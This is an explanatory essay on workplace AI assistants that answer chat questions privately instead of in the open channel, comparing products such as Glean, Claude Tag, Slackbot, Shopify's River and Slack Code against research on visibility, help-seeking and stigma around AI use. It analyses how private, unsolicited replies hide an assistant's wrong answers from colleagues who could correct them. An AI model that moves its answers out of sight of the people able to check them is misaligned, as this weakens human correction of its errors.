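# Unsolicited private replies by workplace AI assistants and the loss of correction by colleagues

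## How a workplace assistant comes to answer in private

A workplace AI assistant reads and writes messages in the chat tool a company's staff use, and it may also act in their other tools. People can call on it by name. Some assistants are also proactive, meaning they read the questions people post in a shared channel and choose to answer some of them without being called on. Several products can show such an answer only to the person who asked, so everyone else in the channel sees a question with no reply under it.

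Suppose an engineer asks in a 40-person Slack channel, "Is Deploy Orchestrator failing with a 500 error supposed to be transient?" The assistant finds an old troubleshooting article and replies, in a message only the engineer can see, that the error is transient and that the fix is to wait a few minutes and deploy again. This was true until last month. Since a migration, the same error means that only half the servers have taken the new version, and deploying again makes things worse. A colleague who worked on the migration sees the question but assumes someone else will answer it. If the assistant had replied in the thread, she could have corrected it in one line.

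The case is made up, but the question is real. Glean sells an assistant that searches a firm's documents and messages, and its *Ask questions and get answers in channels* lists this question among the technical queries that work well. The engineer missed out on social error correction, in which people other than the asker happen to see a wrong answer and correct it. Nobody schedules or assigns this correction, so it depends on the answer being visible to someone who knows better.

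### Whether anyone asked, and who can see

Whether an assistant replies unasked and who can see its reply are separate design choices that are easy to confuse. An unsolicited reply is one the assistant sends without a mention, a direct message or any other request. Every member of the channel can see an open reply, but only the person who asked the question can see a private one, which arrives as a direct message or an ephemeral message. An ephemeral message appears in the shared channel on that person's screen only and is not saved in the channel's history.

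Who sees an assistant's response can be set independently of how the user makes the request. Under the *Slack setup* for the assistant from Alation, a data-management company, a user who mentions the assistant in a channel can have the response sent as a direct message or posted in the thread for everyone.

All four combinations exist in current products. Anthropic's *Work with Claude Tag* gives an example of a reply that is asked for and open. In a 38-member engineering channel, one employee remarks that the checkout page feels slow, and another tags Claude, Anthropic's assistant, to investigate. Claude posts its progress in the thread, where all 38 members can follow it. Databricks' assistant, Genie, can give replies that are asked for and private. People ask it data questions by mentioning it in a channel, and a visibility setting can restrict the response to the person who asked. Workato's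 *Channel support* includes an option for replies that are unasked and open. An administrator can have an agent respond to every message posted in a channel, although by default it responds only to mentions. The engineer's case is unasked and private, and a company can already set up a Glean agent to reply this way.

Colleagues cannot correct a wrong answer in either private combination because they cannot see it, whether or not anyone asked the assistant to reply. The two cases differ in who chose to keep the answer private. Someone who opens a direct message with an assistant has decided to ask a machine, not colleagues. The engineer asked 39 other people, and the assistant, or whoever configured it, moved the answer out of their sight.

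### Glean's automatic reply, step by step

Glean's *Configure bot responses in channels* describes the sequence, which begins when Glean looks for questions among the top-level messages of channels where it is active. To limit noise, by default it responds automatically only when it has a confident answer. It does not reply unprompted inside threads, it stays out of channels that include people from other companies, and it answers only people who have access to Glean. It ignores statements, requests for opinions and questions too vague to answer. It also treats a question that mentions a particular person or team as a request for human action, so it would not have replied automatically if the engineer had named the colleague in the message.

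Companies can also publish their own Glean agents to a channel, each built for one job such as IT help. Glean's *Customize question detection for Agents in Slack* describes a further control for these agents. The builder writes up to 500 characters of plain instructions on which messages deserve a reply, and Glean weighs them together with the message and the agent's stated capabilities. These instructions control when the agent replies, but do not affect the content or accuracy of its answers. The confidence threshold is not much protection in the engineer's case either, since an outdated article that closely matches the question is the sort of source that yields a confident answer.

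Once Glean detects a question, it searches the company's knowledge, including past Slack messages. For a private response, it then posts a prompt to tell the asker that an answer is available. Glean writes the answer only after the asker selects "View" and then "Generate", and shows it with the notice "Only visible to you". Only the offer is unsolicited, which is considerate to the asker, but colleagues have no say in whether they see the answer.

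The answer draws only on material the asker has permission to read. Below it are thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, a bin icon to delete it, a list of sources and, where the settings allow, a "Post in thread" button. The list gives titles and links but no extracts, so the asker has to open the documents to check the answer. Only the asker, who has shown by asking that they do not know the answer, can use these controls.

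If the asker has neither shared nor deleted the response, Glean posts a follow-up message that lets other people request a response of their own. A colleague who requests one gets a new answer based on her own permissions and doesn't see the engineer's. Since her permissions may cover the migration team's documents, her answer could well be correct while the engineer's stays wrong.

### The default has changed

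Glean has one set of visibility settings for agents that a company publishes and another for the general assistant, and the two have changed at different speeds.

For agents, whoever publishes the agent picks the audience. In December 2025 Glean offered three options:

- Option A shows the answer to the asker only, with no way to post it.
- Option B shows it to the asker only, with a button to share it in the thread.
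- Option C shows it to everyone in the channel, and limits the agent to broadly shared sources.

Glean marked option B as recommended, and in April 2026 still called it the recommended choice for most teams. By late November 2026, Glean's *Publishing to Slack* had added option D, which shows everyone an answer based on whatever the asker can read, with a warning that it may reveal sensitive information. Glean still described posting in the channel as valuable when the agent's knowledge is open to the whole organisation, as with IT help or onboarding questions. It also added a tip to choose option B over option C when the agent relies on documents that are not broadly shared.

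The general assistant has changed more. In June 2026 Glean's *Frequently asked questions* stated that responses were private by default and visible to others only in channels with "Public Mode" switched on. By the end of November, Glean's *Enable Public Mode* stated that public replies turn on automatically in every channel the administrator has allowed, and that they cover questions Glean detects by itself as well as direct mentions. Glean's stated reasons are that the whole team gets the information and that people repeat fewer questions. It does not list correction by colleagues as a reason, though the change makes it possible.

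Descriptions of Glean's assistant as private by default therefore rely on older documentation. The assistant can still send unsolicited private replies, but only if someone chooses this. The simplest way is to publish an agent under option A or B. The general assistant may offer another way. If an administrator turns off open replies altogether, unprompted replies are turned off too. But the channel-level controls that Glean described in May 2026 have separate switches for open replies and for replies without a mention, which suggests that members of a channel could turn off open replies and keep unprompted ones.

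Part of the exchange can stay private even when open replies are on. The asker can select "Find more information" under an open answer, and Glean then searches the restricted sources that this person can read. Glean's *Understand Public Mode responses* explains that only the asker sees the result, which covers only new information and reaches the thread only if the asker posts it. This can reverse the engineer's case. If the open answer is out of date and the asker doesn't post the private correction, 39 people are left with an answer that the asker knows is wrong.

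### Claude Tag and Slackbot

By contrast, Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Tag* (June 2026), describes a single Claude in each channel that deals with everyone there, so anyone can see what it is working on and pick up where the last person stopped. Claude Tag is still in public beta.

By default, Claude reads both top-level messages and thread replies in the channels it belongs to, and decides what to do about each. Usually it does nothing, as Anthropic explains in its guide to these replies. It may post a short answer in the thread if it already has one from the channel's history or its own memory and the answer fits in a single message. It investigates untagged messages at greater length only if someone in the channel has told it to take on that kind of work. An answer drawn from a channel's history can be as outdated as one drawn from an old article, so Claude Tag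 might well have given the engineer the same bad advice, but it would have done so in the thread, where the colleague who knew about the migration could see it.

When a discussion leaves a concrete next step that Claude could take for someone, Claude may show that person a card labelled "From Claude, only you can see this", with one button to accept and one to decline. Claude uses the card to offer work, not to answer questions. If the person accepts, Claude starts work, and a message visible to everyone in the thread reports the acceptance and quotes the suggestion. If the person declines, the card disappears and Claude posts nothing. Colleagues therefore see an unwise suggestion only after someone has accepted it, though they can still object.

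Unless an administrator has locked the setting, channel members can set Claude to respond only when mentioned, which also stops the private cards. The setting applies to each channel separately, and there is no organisation-wide version. Claude also tracks whether people in a channel act on its unprompted replies, and sends fewer where they ignore them.

Direct messages to Claude are private and use the sender's own account and connected tools. Fortune (2026) quoted advice given at the launch to use them for "very sensitive data, such as personnel data". So when Claude Tag answers a question in private, someone has nearly always asked it in private.

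Conversations with Slackbot, the assistant built into Slack, are private. Salesforce, which owns Slack, promises users in *Slackbot, the AI teammate for everyone* that their interactions "aren't visible to anyone else". Users open a conversation from the sidebar, which Slack recommends for asking questions without distracting others, and Slackbot answers from whatever they have permission to see. The conversation stays in their own history tab. Users can forward a prompt that worked well to a colleague or a channel, but Slack describes this as a way to share the instructions. Recipients run the prompt and get their own result, without seeing the original answer, as with Glean's follow-up offer.

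Slack used to have a product closer to the open model. Channel Expert was an agent that answered common questions in a channel using that channel's data and passed the rest to human specialists. Customers have been unable to add it since 4 May 2026, and Slack points them to Slackbot. In October 2026 Slack wrote as if customers could already tag Slackbot into a channel, but in late November Salesforce still listed the feature as "coming soon". The later, more cautious description is safer to rely on. Salesforce promotes the feature by saying that a whole team can see and act on the answer, which is also an argument against the private exchanges Slackbot offers in the meantime.

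### What colleagues can see, and what remains

The table sets out what each kind of reply leaves in view.

| Kind of reply | What a colleague in the channel sees | What stays in the channel |
|---|---|---|
| Glean, open | The question and the answer | Both |
| Glean, private, after a mention | The question and, in channels that have added Glean, emoji markers | The question and markers; the answer only if the asker posts it |
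| Glean, private, unsolicited | The question, without markers | The question; the answer only if the asker can and does post it |
| Claude Tag, open | The question, the answer and any work in the thread | All of it |
| Claude Tag, private suggestion | Nothing unless the person accepts it | If accepted, a message quoting it; otherwise nothing |
| Direct message to Claude Tag or Slackbot | Nothing, not even the question | Nothing |

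Glean's emoji markers are the closest thing to a public trace of a private answer. An hourglass on the original message means that Glean is working on it, eyes mean that a suggestion is available, a tick means that someone has shared the suggestion in the channel, and a warning sign means that someone has marked it unhelpful. A colleague who notices the eyes knows that an answer exists and could ask the person who posted the message what it was. The warning sign resembles a correction, but it appears only if someone who can see the answer finds fault with it, and a person who believes a wrong answer has no reason to mark it. Glean does not add these markers when the trigger was proactive, so unsolicited private replies, which colleagues have least reason to expect, come without them.

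Even the asker may lose the answer. Slack's *chat.postEphemeral method*, its developer instructions for sending ephemeral messages, warns that these messages disappear on reload, do not carry over from desktop to phone, and cannot be recovered once the session closes. Slack never writes them to its database as ordinary messages. So if the engineer's second deployment fails that afternoon and the colleague asks where the idea came from, there may be nothing to show her. Other private replies can last longer. Google Chat's equivalent stays until someone deletes it, according to Chat SDK, a toolkit for building bots on several chat platforms, and a direct message leaves the asker a copy to reread or paste elsewhere. Claude Tag also keeps a log of what it has done and who requested each task, but that log is for administrators. It would help someone reconstruct a mistake but is not much use for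 helping colleagues notice one as it happens.

Slack also tells developers to avoid "unexpected or unsolicited ephemeral messages". Glean's two clicks partly meet that advice because the answer comes only on request, but the prompt that leads to it is still unsolicited.

### Where the chain breaks

Social error correction requires someone other than the asker to see the answer, know it is wrong, and say so, and the correction must then reach the people who relied on the answer. Each of these four steps depends on the one before it, so the chance of repairing a wrong answer this way is the product of their probabilities. A private reply reduces the first probability to zero, and therefore the whole product. The colleague in the engineer's channel had the knowledge to correct the answer and may have been willing to speak up, but she could not do so without seeing it.

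The error could still be corrected in other ways. The engineer might distrust the answer and check it, or post it in the thread, where colleagues can see it. The colleague might also answer the original question without knowing that the assistant already has, which would give the engineer two answers that disagree. That could work quite well, and a question that seems to have no reply might even attract more human answers than one with a confident machine reply beneath it. But the colleague would have to write a full answer instead of a one-line objection, and do so before the engineer acts on the private answer or writes "sorted, thanks" under the question. After that, the engineer may also tell someone else that those failures clear up by themselves, and the listener is likely to take this as the engineer's own experience, not something the assistant said.

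An open reply lets colleagues see the answer, but they may still not correct it. The other 39 people may not read it closely, may not know enough to spot the mistake, or may not want to contradict a machine in front of their team. More people can also take a wrong answer as true than if the reply were private, and a correction posted an hour later has to reach all of them.

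## The case for answering in the open

Advocates of open replies expect benefits beyond catching mistakes. Their main example is River, an AI agent that staff at the e-commerce company Shopify use inside Slack. River can read and write code, run tests, query the company's data and propose changes to its software, all in public channels. When someone sends it a direct message, it declines and suggests creating a public channel instead.

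River replies in the open, and only when someone mentions it. Shopify's experience therefore isn't evidence on whether an assistant should speak up unasked, but it shows what can happen when a company rules out private replies.

### Lütke's argument for River

Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, explained the rule to staff in May 2026. *Learning on the Shop floor* (Lütke, 2026) starts with his apprenticeship at a Siemens subsidiary, where he learned to program by watching more experienced people work. He wants Shopify to be a *Lehrwerkstatt*, German for a teaching workshop, where people learn by being near the work.

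Lütke takes seriously the common worry that junior developers will stop learning if AI does their debugging, but he thinks the real danger is AI doing the work where nobody else can watch. In that case, he writes, "the only person who learns anything is the person at the keyboard". He gives two examples of people learning from work done in the open, without anyone having to prepare a lesson. A support engineer sees how a backend engineer elsewhere in Slack uses River to track down a log query, and copies the method the next day. A new hire scrolls back through the #river channel to see how senior colleagues frame their requests before making a first one.

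Lütke also argues that public threads can save time. A direct message may be quick for the two people in it, but someone then has to pass the result on to everyone else who needs it. A public thread turns up in searches, so the next person with the same question may not have to ask.

Lütke's description of his own channel, #tobi_river, is the post's closest example of social error correction. More than 100 people react to threads there, add context, help with reviews and remind him how rusty he is. This is a favourable case, since a chief executive's channel probably attracts more readers than an ordinary engineer's.

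In the 30 days before the post, 5,938 employees worked with River across 4,450 channels, or about four people for every three channels. Even if each of them had used River in three channels, the average channel would have had only four users. These figures may leave out people who only read, so some channels may have had many more readers than users. But Lütke says many people followed his example and work with River in their own channels. A public channel that only one person reads protects against errors about as well as a direct message.

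### The rise in the merge rate

Lütke reports that River opened 1,870 pull requests in Shopify's main codebase in one week and wrote about one in eight of all the pull requests that Shopify merged that week. A pull request is a proposed change to code, which someone reviews before merging it into the shared codebase. Over two months, River's merge rate rose from 36% to 77%. Lütke doesn't define "merge rate", but it presumably means the share of River's pull requests that reviewers accept.

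Shopify did not retrain or switch the model during those two months. Lütke credits the people who were watching, who noticed where River got stuck and wrote down what it should have known. Suppose River keeps proposing database changes that fail because they break one team's naming rule. Someone on the team notices and adds the rule to the instructions River loads in their channel, and the next proposal follows it. One team's instructions can also help others. Lütke mentions a set about Shopify's checkout data that twelve other teams reused.

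In a later account, Shopify's engineers describe a second route. They search the public transcripts for patterns and use what they find to update River's prompts, default settings and "skills", which are files of written knowledge that River loads as needed.

The engineers also describe a good thread. Someone mentions River with a question, and River starts work and posts partial findings. A second person follows a link in their own channel or gets pinged, then adds a constraint or redirects the work. River takes this into account and carries on. The thread remains searchable, so the next person with a similar problem can start from it.

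The second person helps River's user as the colleague could have helped the engineer with the 500 error. But this counts as social error correction only if the second person found the thread by chance rather than being pinged. Shopify doesn't report how often either happens, but it reports a median session length of 19 minutes, which leaves little time for someone to find the thread by chance and step in before River finishes.

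Lütke's explanation for the rise is plausible, but his figures can't establish it. They are Shopify's own, and he describes no comparison group that used River in private over the same period. The merge rate could have risen for other reasons. River was new, and its developers were presumably fixing early faults. Its users were learning which tasks suited it, and people can learn that in private too. Reviewers may have become more willing to accept its work.

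Shopify had also spent about two years preparing its systems for AI by moving its code into a single repository, making its development environments reproducible and writing down how things worked. Most of this came before the rise, so it doesn't explain the timing. But it probably made each new note more useful than it would be at a company with scattered code, so another company that copies River's rule may gain less.

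The published numbers are also hard to reconcile. In a later 30-day period, Shopify merged 3,536 pull requests that River had coauthored. That is only 44% of the roughly 8,000 that River would have opened in 30 days at the pace of that week in May. The two accounts may count different things, or that week may have been unusually busy. River may also have been opening fewer pull requests by then, although the number of people it worked with had grown to more than 7,000. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without a definition of the merge rate.

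Even a well-defined merge rate would be little help in judging River's answers to questions. The later period included 59,918 sessions, about 17 for each merged pull request, so much of River's work probably ended in an answer and no code. People at Shopify routinely review River's pull requests, but nobody is assigned to review an answer about a 500 error, so it matters who happens to see it.

In September 2026, the Business Index newsletter's *Shopify's CEO Calls His Own Staff's AI Output "Slop Grenades"* (2026) reported that Lütke had complained about AI output his staff had not reviewed. The newsletter is a weak source, and the complaint may concern work done with other tools. But if the report is right, Shopify still had trouble getting staff to check AI output, even with an open assistant in thousands of channels.

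### Three benefits of an open answer

Lütke argues that answering in the open lets people correct errors, learn by watching and improve the assistant. These benefits depend on different people seeing the exchange at different times, as the engineer's 500 error shows.

Only an open reply lets someone who knows about the migration read the answer and correct the error before the engineer deploys again, which may be within minutes.

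Learning by watching has no such deadline, since a new hire who reads the thread next month may still learn what the error means or how to ask about it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a short post also titled *Learning on the Shop floor*, compares River with Midjourney, an image generator that people used mainly through public Discord channels in its first few years. Users could see one another's prompts, and Willison believes this contributed to Midjourney's early success because prompting for images was so finicky.

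But anyone can tell when a picture has gone wrong, whereas a reader has to know about the migration to see that the advice about the 500 error is out of date. A new hire learning by watching will not know about it, and will pick up the mistake unless someone has corrected the thread.

To improve the assistant, someone has to find the outdated article and replace it, but that person need not be in the channel. If the company allows it, a maintenance team could look for faults in the logs of private conversations, much as Shopify's engineers do with public ones. The team would often lack the local knowledge to recognise a fault, so open replies still help here, but they are less essential. River's merge rate is mainly evidence of an assistant improving, which is the benefit that depends least on open replies.

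### Slack Code and shared coding sessions

Slack's case for working in the open puts more weight on correction. In August 2026 the company launched Slack Code, which lets coding agents work in temporary channels that a team can share. The launch post, *Slack Code* (Steigman and Bowman, 2026), describes the usual alternative, in which one person prompts an agent in a private tab and the rest of the team finds out afterwards, with no chance to "catch a wrong assumption" or add something only they knew. The engineer's colleague was in the same position, but the employee in Slack's example chose to work in private.

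When someone mentions a supported agent on a larger task, the agent can open a "code channel" for it. Teammates there can see the conversation, the agent's plan, the lines of code it has changed and a live preview of the result. Salesforce (2026) adds that anyone in the channel can pause, redirect or stop the agent mid-task, and that a person must still approve changes before they go into production. Colleagues can therefore stop a mistake before it takes effect, whereas a correction under an ordinary open reply may arrive after the asker has acted on it.

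Nuñez (2026), in *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal*, describes Cognition's demonstration of its coding agent, Devin. Devin picked up a report of a broken feature, worked out who owned the code and tagged that person into the thread. A designer added a design file partway through the task, and Devin used it. Tagging the owner makes correction depend less on who happens to read the thread. If the assistant in the engineer's channel had tagged the team that ran the migration, the colleague who knew the answer was wrong would have had a reason to read it.

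The figures from Slack and Cognition are mostly about speed. More than 70% of code channels open and close within a day, according to Steigman and Bowman. Jeff Wang, a president at Cognition, told reporters that the company merges ten times as many pull requests as it did a few months earlier, with about 40% more staff. Neither figure measures how many mistakes colleagues caught, and faster work leaves them less time to catch any. Wang also suspects that within about a year, changes will go through without a person approving each merge. If so, colleagues who happen to be watching would be one of the few human checks left.

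Code channels are not always open, either. According to Slack's instructions, a private one is open only to members of the original conversation and anyone a member of the code channel adds. People can also start a code channel from a direct message. Even a public code channel moves the work out of the channel where colleagues would have come across it, although updates go back to the message where it started. Slack did this because its own engineers found that long sessions with an agent made ordinary threads cramped and noisy. In the same launch post, Slack also promotes private use, promising to make a direct message to an agent feel as natural as one to a colleague at the next desk.

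Nuñez raises the objection that companies will be overwhelmed by poor work if anyone can summon a coding agent, and reports that Slack's executives see visibility as the remedy. TechRepublic's *Slack Code* (2026), however, points out that visible work is not automatically good work, and that agents could add noise to team conversations. Extra noise would weaken the remedy, because people may stop reading a channel with too many messages.

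### Social translucence

The argument for making work visible is much older than AI assistants. Erickson and Kellogg, two researchers at IBM, set out an influential version in *Social Translucence* (2000). They begin with a door in their building that tended to hit people on the other side. A sign asking people to open it slowly did little good. They argue that a glass window would work better. With a window, the person opening the door can see that someone is there (visibility) and, knowing this, follows the ordinary rule against hitting people with doors (awareness). Even someone who doesn't care about hurting others will slow down, because they have no excuse and the person behind the glass knows it (accountability).

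An open reply makes the advice visible to 39 people, who may later ask why anyone followed it, and this may make the engineer more careful. It does less to make the onlookers accountable. A chat channel usually shows who has written but not who has read, so a colleague who spots the error and stays silent won't have to explain why. Erickson and Kellogg's own chat system, Babble, partly dealt with this by showing each person as a coloured dot that moved towards the centre of a circle when they typed or clicked and drifted outwards when they were inactive. Everyone could see roughly who was paying attention.

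They also describe something close to social error correction in a physical room. Thirty authors had to agree on the order of chapters in a book. They laid the chapters on the floor, and anyone could move any chapter without giving a reason. But people who moved one usually explained why to whoever was nearby, who sometimes persuaded them to put it back. The group finished in half an hour. It helped that many authors stayed close to their own chapters, ready to defend them. The colleague who worked on the migration can't stand beside her subject in a Slack channel, so she would have to notice the one message about it among all the others.

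Erickson and Kellogg chose the word "translucence" over "transparency" because people behave differently depending on who is watching and how many people are watching. They expect knowledge work to go best in a "semiprivate" setting, where a fairly small group feels safe enough to try out tentative ideas and controls what it shares with the rest of the organisation. Their argument supports an open reply in a 40-person channel better than it supports River's rule, which exposes every conversation to the whole company.

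Erickson and Kellogg's evidence for any of this is modest. Besides the developers, about eight groups had used Babble, for two to six months each, and most were small, with members who largely knew one another. They describe the habits that formed, such as waiting for a person's dot to move before contacting them, but they did not measure whether visibility led people to correct more errors.

### Leonardi's field study

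In *Social Media, Knowledge Sharing, and Innovation* (2014), the communication researcher Paul Leonardi set out his theory of communication visibility, which concerns what people learn from messages between other people. When employees can read their coworkers' messages, which Leonardi calls message transparency, they can work out what those coworkers know. When they can see who writes to whom, which he calls network translucence, they can work out who might introduce them to an expert. Both improve employees' metaknowledge, meaning their knowledge of who knows what and who knows whom. Leonardi expects people with good metaknowledge to duplicate less work and to learn from other people's experience as well as their own.

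Leonardi based the theory on a field study at a credit card company with 15,000 employees. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Unexpected Payoffs of Employee "Eavesdropping"* identifies the company as Discover Financial Services. The company was about to introduce an internal social network. According to Quartz's *Why more companies should encourage their employees to use social media*, Leonardi compared a marketing group that got access to the network with a demographically similar operations group that did not. At the start and again after six months, he tested what each group knew about its colleagues.

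The marketing group became 31% better at identifying who knew what. It also became better at identifying who knew whom, by 71% according to Quartz and 88% according to Leonardi's published figure. The operations group did not improve on either measure. The average employee posted only about one message a week, so most of the gain probably came from reading what others wrote.

This is stronger evidence than Shopify's because it includes a comparison group. But Leonardi compared two existing departments and did not assign individuals at random, so something else that happened in marketing during those six months could have contributed. The large percentages also reflect a very low starting point. Leonardi said the 71% meant people were "just getting up to speed".

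Later studies of similar networks point the same way. In *Knowledge Brokering in an Era of Communication Visibility*, van Zoonen and Sivunen (2023) found that employees' use of these networks was associated with perceiving messages and connections as more visible. Horta Ribeiro, Shapiro and Suri (2025) used data on actual communication from 99 companies, comparing changes at companies that adopted a network with changes elsewhere. They found that adoption made communication within companies denser by creating new ties between people.

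All of this research concerns people's knowledge of one another and their connections, and none of it measures how often wrong answers get corrected. It is still relevant to the engineer's case, because if the engineer had seen the colleague discussing the migration, he or she would have known to ask her by name, and naming her would also have kept Glean's assistant from replying automatically.

But in Leonardi's study, people were writing to one another. When an assistant answers in the open, readers learn what the asker is working on and what the assistant found, but not which colleagues understand the subject, unless the assistant names someone or a colleague joins in. A team could therefore see every answer and still lose track of who knows what. If the colleague corrects the assistant in the thread, she fixes the answer and also shows the rest of the channel whom to ask about the migration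 next time.

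## The case for answering in private

The benefits of an open answer depend on someone posting the question where colleagues can read it, and some people never do. Asking for help or relying on AI in front of colleagues can damage a person's standing. People may also experiment more freely when nobody is watching, and a wrong answer may do less harm if only one person reads it.

### The social cost of asking

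In *Seeking Help in Times of Need*, Fiona Lee draws on her own studies of why people at work avoid asking for help even when it is easy to get. Organisations reward people who look competent, independent and superior, but asking for help means admitting to not knowing something, depending on someone else and implying that the helper knows more. Leaders and other high-status people are even less likely to seek help with a challenge, because they fear losing power.

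Lee's main example is Perkin-Elmer, which made the Hubble Space Telescope's mirror. The company brought its former technical director, Roderic Scott, out of retirement to advise the team, but the team avoided him. When he knocked on the door of the polishing room, the technicians told one another not to let him in and to turn up the radio. As tests revealed worse and worse problems, the lead engineer restricted access to the results. The mirror went into space with a serious flaw, although the company had plenty of experts who could have caught it.

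This example is awkward for advocates of private answers because the team protected its image by keeping its work private, which also kept the experts from correcting that work.

Whether asking for help makes someone look less competent depends on how they ask. Yihao Liu and a graduate student at the University of Illinois found that people rated a coworker as less competent after that coworker asked others to solve a problem, which the researchers call dependent help-seeking. Ratings did not fall when the coworker asked for the skills to solve it themselves, which they call autonomous help-seeking. According to the University of Illinois' *How asking for help can benefit (or hurt) your job review* (2021), people tend toward dependent help-seeking when red tape or unclear roles hinder them, and toward autonomous help-seeking when a problem offers a chance to learn.

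The engineer who asked whether a 500 error was transient wanted to know whether to wait, not how the deployment system works. Many of the quick factual questions that suit an assistant are like this, so they may be among the most uncomfortable to ask in public. Managers may not notice this, because people underestimate how uncomfortable it is to seek help, as Bohns and Flynn argued in *Why didn't you just ask?* (2010).

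But an unsolicited private reply comes too late to spare the engineer most of the embarrassment of asking in public, because 39 people have already seen the question. It can still hide that the answer was, for example, on the first page of the team's handbook, and it lets the engineer ask a naive follow-up question in private. The research on help-seeking supports letting people message an assistant directly much more than it supports unsolicited private replies.

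Lee also suggests remedies that don't require privacy. Leaders can ask for help openly, and companies can make it easy to ask peers instead of superiors. At Shopify, Lütke asks for help openly when he works with River in public. His example may not reassure a new hire, though, because a chief executive risks less by looking out of practice.

### Why employees hide their use of AI

An assistant that replies openly also shows colleagues who relies on AI, and they may think less of the people who do. Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* describes an experiment in which 961 American knowledge workers judged identical pieces of work. When they learned that a colleague had used AI, they were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend that person for a prominent project and far more likely to call them lazy. Atlassian sells workplace software, but academic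 research has found similar attitudes. According to Shein's *AI Adoption Barrier That Managers Might Overlook, Says Duke Researchers* (2025), Reif, Larrick and Soll of Duke University found that peers see employees who use AI as less competent and less motivated.

Junior staff may have the most to lose if colleagues see them getting help from AI. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of freelancers, cites research suggesting that evaluators penalise novices more heavily than established professionals when they think AI produced the work.

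Letting others see how much people rely on AI can affect what they do as well as how they feel. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 remote workers, who hoped for a contract extension that depended on an evaluator's feedback, to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. When the evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, they followed its recommendations less often and did the job less well, even though they knew the evaluator's task was to judge how accurate they would be with AI help. They feared that heavy reliance would suggest a lack of confidence in their own judgement. An earlier online experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), found that such concerns reduced both AI use and performance more among minority participants than among white participants.

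Almog's result is the best evidence that visibility can make people reject useful advice. But the workers in his study faced an evaluator who had influence over their next contract. Peers in a shared channel may exert less pressure than an evaluator, or more, since they will still be colleagues next year.

Other workers keep using AI but hide it. For *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 knowledge workers who used AI at least once a week. Stigma only partly explained why they hid it. Some interviewees saw removing the signs of AI from their work as proof of their expertise, because finding and fixing the AI's errors and odd phrasing took professional knowledge.

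Allwork.Space's *Most workers use AI* (2026) reports that nearly 80% of the workers in Atlassian's study said they openly told managers and coworkers that they use AI. People who conceal their AI use may well conceal it from a survey, but the figure is high enough to cast doubt on any claim that most staff need to hide their use.

Hiding AI use also has drawbacks. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* describes research by Schilke and Reimann, which found that people who disclose their use of AI lose some trust, but people whose secret use comes to light can lose the most. Xia and colleagues found that hiding also deprives coworkers of chances to learn, the benefit Lütke wanted from public threads. A private default might therefore help individuals use AI now while preserving the stigma that makes them want privacy.

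The stigma of using AI is probably weakest for unsolicited replies. The engineer asked colleagues, so a public reply from the assistant would not show that the engineer had turned to AI. Mentioning River in a public channel would show this, because everyone there can see the request.

### A private answer or no answer

If the only assistant answers in public, people who dread being seen asking may guess, spend an hour searching, or paste the question into a personal chatbot that has no information about the company. A private answer is better than what these people would otherwise have had, and they lose no correction by it, because colleagues would never have seen an answer to correct.

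Suppose, for illustration, that a company's staff have 100 questions and its assistant answers 90% correctly. If it answers in private, they ask all 100 and get 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones. If it answers in the open, suppose they keep 20 questions to themselves and colleagues correct half of the wrong answers. The remaining 80 questions then produce 76 right answers and four wrong ones.

The private assistant gives staff 14 more right answers and six more wrong ones. It is the better choice unless a wrong answer does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a right one does good. A wrong answer about a half-finished migration could easily do that much harm, but one about where to find an expenses form probably would not.

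This calculation favors the private assistant because it treats an unasked question as worthless, when many people would find the answer some other way. The result also depends heavily on how many questions people keep to themselves, which research on help-seeking and hidden AI use has not measured for a workplace channel.

A company can also let employees ask an assistant privately or publicly, as Claude Tag does with direct messages and channel threads. Employees who are embarrassed to ask in public can then send a direct message, while questions posted in a channel are still answered where colleagues can see the answers. The fear of asking is therefore a good argument against River's refusal to answer direct messages, but a weak one for replying privately to a public question.

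### Bernstein's factory experiment

The best-known evidence that people work better unobserved comes from *The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012), a study of what was then the world's second-largest mobile phone factory, a plant in southern China with 14,000 workers. The factory's managers had made work as visible as they could. They could see across floors as long as several football fields, hat colours showed each person's role, and a whiteboard at each line displayed hourly output.

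Bernstein first placed three Chinese-born students on the lines as ordinary workers, and only three senior managers knew who they were. In a month, the students gathered about 800 hours of observations. Their colleagues taught them a "ton of little tricks" for working faster, and then taught them to stop using these whenever a manager came into view.

One trick involved bar-code stickers. Workers were supposed to stick each code on a part and then scan it. Instead, they scanned the codes while the stickers were still lined up on the roll, and one student judged their way of applying the stickers to be at least four times as fast. Lines slowed down when managers watched because workers went back to the official methods.

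The workers earned a flat rate per shift, so working faster didn't raise their pay. They hid their methods because explaining them took effort and could get them into trouble. The suggestion boxes stayed empty, and a former line leader said that operators had good ideas but lacked the kind of data managers wanted as proof.

Bernstein then returned to run an experiment. He had planned to make the lines more visible, but changed his mind after one of his students heard an operator say how productive they could be with curtains around the line. He chose two of 16 lines at random and had the factory surround them with curtains for five months. Each line had a day shift and a night shift, so he could compare four groups of workers behind curtains with 28 in the open.

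The curtained groups averaged 216 defect-free units an hour before the change and 240 after it, a rise of 11%, while the other groups went from 219 to 218. Bernstein describes the gain as up to 10–15%. In his more detailed statistical models, which allow for lasting differences between lines, it is 15 to 17 units an hour, or roughly 7–8%. The effect also held up in a stricter test that used only two averages for each group, one from before the curtains and one from after.

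People sometimes work harder just because they know someone is studying them. Bernstein could partly rule this out because the night shift believed the curtains were for something the day shift was doing. Workers who began the study on nights improved slightly more than those who began on days.

Operators attributed the gain in roughly equal parts to three changes. They could fix small problems immediately, such as by moving to a neighbour's station when work piled up there. They could try out new ideas before having to defend them, and Bernstein's students counted 16 such ideas in the first week. They also wasted less time on interruptions and on pretending to follow the official method.

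Privacy also made the workers more honest with one another. On the whiteboard outside the curtain, they still reported smooth hourly figures that matched their targets, but inside they put the true figures on screens the whole line could see.

### From the factory floor to the channel

The curtain hid workers from managers and passers-by, but workers on the line could still see each other and point out a bad shortcut. The closest equivalent in chat is an open reply in a small team channel that managers don't read. An ephemeral message is more like a curtain around each worker, which Bernstein did not test. He limits his findings to groups, and mentions a study by Mas and Moretti in which supermarket cashiers worked faster when faster colleagues could see them.

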